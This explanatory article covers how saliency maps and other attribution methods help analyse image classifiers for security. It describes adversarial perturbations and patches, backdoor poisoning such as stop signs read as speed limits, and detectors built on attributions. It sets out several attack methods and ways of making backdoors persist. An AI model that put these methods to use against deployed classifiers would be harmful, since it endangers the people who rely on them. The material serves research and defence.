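# Saliency maps and other explanations in the security analysis of image classifiers

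## What are saliency maps, and which attacks are they used to study?

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, shows how important each pixel or region of an image is to a classifier's output. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the image. If a classifier labels a photo "dog" and the map is bright over the animal's face, the face mattered most to that label, as measured by the method used to make the map. Researchers first made saliency maps to understand and debug image classifiers. Security analysts use them for the narrower purpose of finding the part of an image, or the flaw in a model, that an attacker can use to force a wrong label.

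An explanation is any output of an interpretability tool, and saliency maps are one kind. Feature synthesis produces another kind by generating new images that strongly activate a chosen output. These images describe the model as a whole instead of its response to one photo. Concept-based tools rank named properties, such as stripes or the colour red, by how much they influence the model's output for a class.

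### From pixels to a label

Most of the research concerns convolutional networks. The input to such a network is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour photo. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a feature map, a new grid whose large values mark the places where the filter's pattern occurs. The layer then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Many layers also shrink the map by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

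*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network of that period. It takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters of 7 × 7 and produces, after pooling, 96 feature maps of 55 × 55. The fifth and last convolutional layer ends in 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. When Zeiler and Fergus looked at what activated the maps, they found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The maps in the fifth layer still keep rough location, but the fully connected layers that follow combine all positions and lose it.

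The last layer produces one number for each class $c$, the logit $S_c(x)$ for the image $x$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

and the label is the class with the highest probability. The distinction between logit and probability matters for explanations, because a class can gain probability without gaining any score of its own. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Lower the second logit to 0 and the first class rises to 0.88, although its logit has not moved.

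Training uses an algorithm called back-propagation to compute how the error would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The same algorithm can also compute how a logit would change with each input pixel while the weights stay fixed. Three of the four methods below use derivatives of this kind.

### Four ways to score a pixel

The oldest of the four is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

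$$S_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest absolute value of $w$ among its colour channels $k$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{ijk} \right|.$$

One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the logit. In a related experiment, where they synthesized an image to represent a class, they said they preferred the logit to the probability because an optimizer can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes.

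The input gradient measures how much the logit would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributes to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and a gradient map would mark the variable as irrelevant even though it accounts for the entire rise from 0 to 1. A classifier that is already very sure of its label may well be in a similarly flat region.

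Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image. The method moves in a straight line from baseline to image, gathers the gradients on the way, and multiplies their average by the distance the pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

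Here $F$ is the output under study. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which correctly matches the change in output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations along the path are enough in practice.

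Integrated gradients thus measures contribution relative to the chosen baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the pixel equals its baseline, so with a black baseline a purely black patch receives no attribution, whatever its effect. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, accepts that several sets of axioms single out the same formula, but objects that each set fixes the class of methods and the path beforehand. These choices affect the attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the entire attribution to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing and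 averages over many paths, assigns half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to whole objects and parts and still keep some information about place. The method first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the gradient of the logit averaged over the $Z$ cells of the map:

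$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

A case with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the gradients over the four cells of the first map are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so that its weight is 0.5, and those over the second map are −1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives −0.25. Then

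$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and after the ReLU only the top-left cell stays lit, with a value of 2. The bottom-right cell held evidence against the class, and the finished picture gives no sign of it. Selvaraju and colleagues remove such cells deliberately, on the ground that they probably belong to other objects in the photo, and they found that maps without the ReLU located objects less well.

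Averaging also discards information about which cells the logit is sensitive to. If the first map's gradients were 0, 0, 1 and 1, its weight would still be 0.5 and the top-left cell would still light up, even though a small change in that cell would not change the logit. Grad-CAM therefore combines activations, which show where a feature is present, with weights that measure how sensitive the logit is to that feature on average. The resulting map is also coarse. For VGG and AlexNet, two common test models, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels when the map is stretched over a photo 224 pixels wide.

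Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photo and recorded the classifier's output at each position. If $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with region $r$ covered, the score of the region is the drop

$$O_r = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus r}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability of the correct class rather than its logit, so their maps also reflect changes in the scores of competing classes. In their photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball stayed visible, the label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Strong activity inside the network therefore doesn't reliably show what decides the label.

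Occlusion is the easiest of the four methods to interpret because it measures the effect of a large, real change. But it is slow, since the network must run again for every position of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM produces similar maps at least ten times faster. Sundararajan and colleagues object to all tests that alter pixels, because a photo with a grey square in it resembles nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

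### Adversarial examples and patches

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify a photo by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation. They computed the perturbation by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same perturbation often worked on a second network trained on different photos, so the effect was not specific to one training run. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier err. Formal definitions usually require the distance $\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert$ between the original image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde{x}$ to be very small.

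Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks. As a simplified example, a logit might be a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photo, with weights of average size 0.01 and pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, would move the logit by about 15, though no single pixel would change enough for anyone to notice. In a real network, the input gradient takes the place of those weights, so an attacker can use the same derivative that produces a saliency map to decide which way to shift each pixel. The problem persists after more than a decade of attacks and defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)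 indicates.

An adversarial patch is a visible fragment of image, such as a printed sticker, that causes a chosen error when it appears in many different scenes. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes patches that work anywhere in the picture and under a wide range of transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. When a sticker made for the class "toaster" was placed on a table, the network VGG16 classified the photo as a toaster with 99% confidence. Patches are a natural first target for saliency maps because they work by being extremely salient to the network, whereas a perturbation spread thinly over the whole photo has no single spot for a map to mark.

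In both attacks, the attacker leaves the model unchanged. They study the trained network, or a similar one, and search for an input that makes the model fail.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples. Crude poisoning makes a model worse, which an ordinary accuracy test will reveal. A backdoor, which some sources call a trojan, is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a pattern, an object or a style. Attackers most often plant backdoors by poisoning data, but an attacker with enough access can also edit the model's weights or architecture directly.

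Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) set out the standard vocabulary in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. The attacker replaces the pixels under a mask with the trigger in some of the training images. A corrupted-label attack also changes the labels of these images to the target class, the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to output, while a clean-label attack leaves the correct labels in place. The poisoning ratio is the share of poisoned images in the training set. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. It excludes images that really belong to the target class, since they would count as successes even if the trigger had no effect.

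The first standard backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Its first experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies of training images with false labels and retrained the network. They repeated the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give triggered digits the attacker's label in at most 0.09% of cases.

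A more realistic test used a detector of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. They were meant to make the detector classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images, average (%) | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (%) | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
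|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Two of the three backdoored detectors have nearly the same average accuracy as the clean one, but all three are less accurate on speed-limit signs, by 12 points with the bomb trigger. A buyer who checked the accuracy for each class might have noticed the drop if they knew what a clean network would score. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

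The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its fully connected layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network derived from a detector without the backdoor scored 70.2% on images with the trigger. The paper's often-cited 25-point drop comes from a strengthened version of the attack, in which the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before handing over the model. After retraining, that network scored 45.1% on triggered images, and its accuracy on clean images fell to 68.3%.

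In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of these neurons in the last convolutional layer, active only when the trigger was present. Grad-CAM reads its feature maps from that same layer, so a map made from a triggered image may show the trigger. Two later attacks described by Guo and colleagues have no compact region for a heat map to highlight. One warps the whole image slightly, too smoothly for people to notice. The other uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger, a single faint pattern that fools a network on many images.

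### Why finished models need inspection

Gu and colleagues considered two kinds of user. One sends training data to an outside company and receives a trained network. The other downloads a pretrained network and adapts it. Both can measure accuracy on their own images, but a network with a backdoor designed to preserve accuracy on clean images passes that test.

The fullest official account of this problem is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The report explains why the programme concentrated on models that had already been trained. Many organizations get models from vendors or public repositories, or build on somebody else's pre-trained network, and can see little or nothing of the data and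 training process behind them. No single organization can vet all that material. Large image collections are sometimes scattered over many web domains, and an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the images it used to serve. Security researchers have also found misconfigured hosting platforms where an intruder could have altered customers' models.

Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack when the teams ran them on models from public repositories. That result is only as reliable as the detectors, and they acknowledge that missed backdoors are always possible. Most known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Public repositories have also held simpler malicious models, which run harmful code on the user's computer without needing a trigger. The case for inspecting models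 for backdoors therefore rests on the opportunity to plant them and the failure of ordinary testing to find them, and much less on a record of actual harm.

### What a defender may hold

Which saliency methods a defender can use depends on their access to the model. Guo and colleagues separate white-box defences, where the defender can read the weights and internal activations, from black-box defences, where the defender can see only inputs and outputs. The input gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM need white-box access. Occlusion needs only the class scores, so it works on a model behind a web service if the service returns scores as well as a label.

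Analysis is easiest for someone who has both the model and a suspicious image, such as a photo of a stop sign that a car's software read as a speed limit. They can apply all four saliency methods immediately and look for a bright region that should not determine the label. It is harder with only the model, as is usual for a buyer before deployment, because a saliency map needs an image to explain and a backdoored network behaves normally without the trigger. Feature synthesis and trigger inversion are relevant in this case. Trigger inversion optimizes an input pattern to recover the trigger from the model itself, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests.

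Clean data is a set of ordinary, correctly labelled images. It lets a defender measure the model's normal accuracy, compare its explanations on familiar inputs, and check that an attempted repair has not damaged it, but it cannot trigger a backdoor by itself.

A defender with the training set can search it for poisoned images. Guo and colleagues point out that false labels are easy to spot in such a search, which is why clean-label attacks exist. Whoever trained the model can run this search, but a customer who downloads the finished network seldom has the training set.

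## What do saliency maps show about adversarial images?

An attacker can use the input gradient both to decide which way to shift each pixel and to estimate how far many small shifts together will move a class score. Defenders have used the same connection to train networks whose gradients are less useful to an attacker, and to look for adversarial examples by their unusual attributions.

### How far small changes can move a score

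Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the logit $S_c$ with respect to pixel value $i$, and suppose that an attacker may change every pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. By the linear approximation behind the input gradient, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logit by

$$S_c(x+\delta) - S_c(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker gets the most out of each term by moving the pixel value the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Each term then equals $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and the largest possible change is about

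$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

Suppose three pixels have the gradient (0.2, −0.1, 0.05) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The attacker raises the first and third pixels by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$, which produces a shift of 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.035. A colour photo has many thousands of terms instead of three, which is why the shift in the previous section's simplified classifier was 15.

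A finished heat map doesn't supply this sum directly. The map of Simonyan and colleagues keeps only the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, while the estimate needs all of them. There is also a more serious problem. A label changes only when another class overtakes the first, so the attacker has to close the gap between two logits. To first order, a rival class $k$ can win once

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial (S_c - S_k)}{\partial x_i} \right| \ge S_c(x) - S_k(x).$$

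If the rival class's gradient at the same three pixels is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.05), the difference between the gradients is (0.3, −0.2, 0). Its absolute values add up to 0.5, so changes of 0.1 per pixel can close a gap of up to 0.05 between the two scores. The third pixel has a positive gradient for both classes, but changing it doesn't help the attacker because it changes both scores equally.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, turn this reasoning into an estimate of the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes. They measure the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any one pixel:

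$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{k \neq c} \frac{S_c(x) - S_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla S_c(x) - \nabla S_k(x) \rVert}.$$

For a ReLU network, the formula is exact if every logit stays linear all the way to the boundary, but the boundary usually lies beyond that linear region. Etmann and colleagues still found the estimate useful when they tested it on 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photos). On both, it correlated strongly with the size of the perturbations found by a strong attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. However, they had trained these networks with a penalty on large gradients, which they suspect makes networks more linear on ImageNet. The correlation could be weaker for networks trained without it.

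*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a tiny network that shows how the linear estimate fails. The network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes a smooth version of the logical AND. Its output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), an average slope of 14. Extending that line by another 0.2 would predict a further rise of 2.8, but the output cannot exceed 1. When either input is close to 0, the gradient is small and does not indicate the steep rise farther away, so a small gradient is weak evidence of safety.

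Attackers deal with the curvature by taking shorter steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in a single step, using the gradient of the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each and keeps the total change within $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces an error, and lets the attacker set how high the network's confidence in the wrong class should be. Most of the tests below use these three attacks.

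### Choosing pixels with an adversarial saliency map

Papernot and colleagues built a saliency map for an attacker who wants to change the label and would like to alter as few pixels as possible. For a target class $t$ and network outputs $F_j$, their adversarial saliency map starts from two derivatives at each pixel,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i},$$

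and gives the pixel the value

$$M_i = \begin{cases} a_i\,|b_i| & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ and } b_i < 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A pixel ranks high only if brightening it raises the target class's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. Papernot and colleagues computed derivatives of the network's outputs before the softmax, because the softmax made the derivatives extreme and the maps less accurate.

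Very few pixels satisfy both conditions on their own, so the attack scores pixels in pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$, and another has $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$. Each narrowly fails one condition, but their sums, $a = 4.5$ and $b = -5.9$, satisfy both and give the pair a score of about 26.6.

The attack picks the best pair of pixels, sets both to full brightness, computes a new map and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels. Each step is as large as the pixel allows, so the attack uses the gradient to rank pixels, not to predict how far the score will move.

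Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, a small convolutional network, by trying to make it classify each of 30,000 MNIST digits as each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, and took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The digits 1 and 7 were harder targets than 0, 8 and 9.

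People could usually still read the altered digits. In an online study with 349 participants, they classified 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels. Above that threshold, accuracy fell to 71%. Papernot and colleagues take this to mean that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but participants were asked only whether the image was a digit and which one, not whether anyone had tampered with it. Thirty-two pixels at full brightness may be easy to notice even if the digit remains legible.

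The experiment also had a result useful for defence. When the attack started from an entirely black image, it drew recognizable digits for 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the map had picked out strokes that belong to those digits, along with whatever else the network responds to.

For defenders, Papernot and colleagues proposed measuring the share of pixels, or pairs of pixels, that have a value of zero in the first map. The larger that share, the fewer useful changes the attacker can make at the start. Averaged over 1,000 digits, the share roughly followed the measured difficulty of turning one digit into another. Calculating it requires one map per image and target class, without running an attack. But like every local estimate, it is limited, because later maps in the attack may show useful changes that are not in the first one.

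Papernot and colleagues tested the method only on digits, but saw no reason why it should do worse on larger networks. The number of pairs is an obvious obstacle for larger images, since a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and a 224 × 224 colour photo has more than 11 billion pairs of pixel values.

### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

If large gradients make a network vulnerable, a defender can try to train them away. Adversarial training does this indirectly. Before each update of the weights $\theta$, the training program searches for the worst permitted perturbation of the training images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error $L$ on the perturbed images:

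$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

By the estimate above, the inner maximum is roughly $L(x,y;\theta) + \varepsilon \sum_i |\partial L / \partial x_i|$. Adversarial training therefore acts approximately like a penalty on the gradient at every pixel. A strong feature, such as the outline of an animal, reduces the error enough to outweigh its share of the penalty, but a faint statistical pattern spread over the whole photo does not.

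Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove a version of this for an artificial task with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of many weak features is random noise plus a small shift toward the label. With 10,000 weak features, a shift of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes the mean to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

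Robustness therefore requires giving up some accuracy on clean inputs. In this task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19% under attack. The proof covers only the artificial task, but Tsipras and colleagues found similar losses of clean accuracy on real images when they trained on the full datasets.

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradients of the error for MNIST, for the small colour photos of CIFAR-10 and for a subset of ImageNet. In ordinary networks the gradients looked like noise. In adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. When the researchers changed images along the gradient much more than the training attacks had, the images from robust networks began to resemble another class, while those from ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.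 Their explanation is that people also ignore the small perturbations used in training, so a network that learns to ignore them relies on features more like those people use.

Etmann and colleagues tried to put a number on "looks like the object". They define the alignment between an image and its gradient as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S_c(x)|}{\lVert \nabla S_c(x) \rVert}.$$

A two-class linear classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum. For an image of two pixels, (3, 4), the weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, give an alignment of 5, and the weights (1, 0) give an alignment of 3. In both cases the alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. So for such a classifier, the gradient's alignment with the image and the resistance to attack are the same quantity. In a ReLU network, the logit equals $x \cdot \nabla S_c(x)$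 plus a term from the network's biases (its constant offsets), and this extra term weakens the link between alignment and resistance.

Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on ImageNet with seven strengths of gradient penalty. On ImageNet, the median alignment between an image and its gradient map rose steadily with the median robustness, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet network, they found no correlation between a photo's alignment and its robustness. A clear gradient map for one photo of a stop sign is therefore weak evidence that the photo is hard to attack, even if clearer maps on average are a sign of a more robust network.

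Later work has also qualified the connection between robustness and clear gradients across networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a survey from 2020, reports that robustness methods other than adversarial training also produce clearer gradients. It also warns that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on visual inspection. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead computed the similarity between a network's gradients and the direction in which an image would become more probable under the data distribution. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. Excessively robust networks trained on small ImageNet images lost both accuracy and alignment. A moderately robust network and an excessively robust one can therefore have the same degree of alignment.

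Clear gradients don't guarantee robustness either. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the labels stay the same and the same attacks succeed. But it adds $\nabla h$ to the gradient of each logit, and $h$ can be chosen to make the saliency map look like almost anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of standard classifiers can be altered arbitrarily without affecting accuracy, which also makes it possible to manipulate explanations. The paper uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class, on the grounds that robust gradients resist such changes. That argument applies to the gradient of the error, which the attack in training follows, but not to $h$, which cancels out of the error. For a security analysis, maps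 of differences between logits are therefore safer than the map of a single logit.

Training a network to have image-like gradients might still make it more robust in practice. Etmann and colleagues suggest a penalty for this purpose, but point out that testing it is difficult because part of the penalty shrinks the gradient, which would help against attacks even if aligning the gradient with the image did not.

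### Detecting adversarial images by their attributions

SentiNet detects adversarial patches by searching for the compact bright region that a patch leaves on a saliency map. Several research groups have examined the overall pattern of the attributions to detect perturbations spread over a whole photo.

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies occlusion to one input value at a time, setting it to zero and measuring how much the predicted class's probability drops. These drops vary more from pixel to pixel in adversarial images than in ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues think this is because attacks push images into unstable regions near a decision boundary. They measure the variation by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the drops, and flag an image if the range exceeds a threshold.

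That simple version misses many attacks that push the image well past the boundary, where the wrong class has a high probability. The full method, ML-LOO, therefore also computes the interquartile range for neurons in intermediate layers, and combines all the ranges using logistic regression, a simple weighted classifier. Including these layers takes no extra runs of the network, but the method still needs one run for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photo.

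For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals, then tested it on another 1,000 of each. They report the share of adversarial images caught when the threshold lets the detector wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary images. The results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training:

| Attack in training | Attack in test | Caught at 1% false alarms (%) | At 5% (%) | At 10% (%) |
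|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | same | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| PGD | same | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed confidence | same | 25 | 42 | 59 |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed confidence | low confidence | 12 | 21 | 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed confidence | high confidence | 87 | 94 | 97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | PGD | 21 | 48 | 65 |
| Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | 4 | 14 | 37 |

The rows with mixed confidence matter most for security, because the attacker chooses how confident the classifier should be in the wrong label. Even on these images, Yang and colleagues' detector, ML-LOO, did better than three competing detectors, which caught between 6% and 17% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. ML-LOO also worked well on some attacks it had not been trained on. After training only on Carlini–Wagner images, it caught 91% of the images made with Papernot and colleagues' saliency attack at the same false-alarm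 rate.

When adversarial images are rare, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 98% of them will find 98 in a stream of 100,000 images and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, analyzed the last layer of neurons before the class scores instead of the pixels. They used SHAP, which divides credit for an output among its inputs by a rule for sharing gains among the players of a cooperative game. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each image receives 640 attributions, which they call its signature. They then trained a small neural network to tell the signatures of ordinary images from those of adversarial ones.

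A signature can be drawn as a picture, with one row for each neuron and one column for each class, to show which neurons an attack has affected. In Fidel and colleagues' example, the signatures of ordinary car photos had five distinctive rows. After an attack made the network classify a car as a cat, two of the five remained, and some of the marks typical of cats appeared. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the three lost rows correspond to fragile features, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, and the two remaining rows to robust ones. They call this speculation, and it rests on one example, but it illustrates how an analyst could look for vulnerable neurons as well as vulnerable pixels. In a two-dimensional projection of all the signatures, ordinary images formed ten clusters, one for each class, and adversarial images formed an eleventh.

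Fidel and colleagues tested the detector on 9,339 ordinary and 7,995 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, and on nearly 20,000 MNIST images, about half of them adversarial. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random ordinary one, was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To imitate an unknown attack, they left each type of attack out of the training in turn and tested the detector on it. The AUC was then 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. This is broader evidence of transfer than Yang and colleagues give, though a training set with many attacks may well include one that closely resembles the attack left out.

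The strength of the perturbations in the training images also affects detection. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) describes a detector network that takes saliency maps as input, tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with four attacks. The detector did poorly on small perturbations when it was trained on large ones, but training on small perturbations generalized acceptably to larger ones.

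All these figures describe attacks aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools both. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to detectors that train a second neural network on saliency maps, and it applies equally to Fidel and colleagues' detector, which is also a neural network. Fidel and colleagues left such attacks to future work, noting that they would be difficult because SHAP values are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient through them. This does not rule them out, because some attacks need no gradients. The boundary attack, which Yang and colleagues included in their tests, uses only the classifier's decisions.

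An earlier detector's record is a reason for caution. *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, which Tao and colleagues published in 2018, was designed for face recognition. It first finds neurons that respond to attributes people can name, such as the eyes or the nose. According to *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), one test substitutes an attribute in a face, another preserves it, and the neurons that both tests select become the "witnesses" for that attribute. The defender then makes a copy of the network in which the witnesses have more influence and the other neurons have less.

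Both networks should give an ordinary face the same identity, because the original relies largely on the same visible attributes. An adversarial face should lose its false identity when the nameless neurons lose influence, so the defender treats any disagreement between the two networks as a sign of attack. The detector does not check whether an identity is correct, so it misses a false identity that both networks give. In 2019 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini re-evaluated the detector and found that it was not robust to adversarial examples.

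## Can a saliency map locate a trigger in a suspicious image?

A defender who has both the network and a suspicious photo can compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, which should be bright over any trigger. But the map of an ordinary speed-limit sign is bright somewhere too, perhaps over the numerals, so after finding the region that determined the label, the defender still has to work out whether it is a trigger or a normal part of the scene.

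### Maps with and without the trigger

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, compared Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary traffic-sign classifier and a backdoored one whose trigger was a small square. Adding the square to a photo hardly changed the ordinary classifier's map. In the backdoored classifier, the map for the target class highlighted the square, while the map for the true class highlighted a different area.

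Xu and colleagues found it much harder to remove the network's response to the trigger than to see where the trigger was. As in the BadNets experiments, the trigger strongly activated some neurons in the last convolutional layer. They tried to remove the backdoor by deleting the neurons with the highest activations, but attack success fell only from 81.61% to 48.42%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.91% to 95.21%. A stricter cut-off reduced attack success to 42.99% and accuracy to 91.38%.

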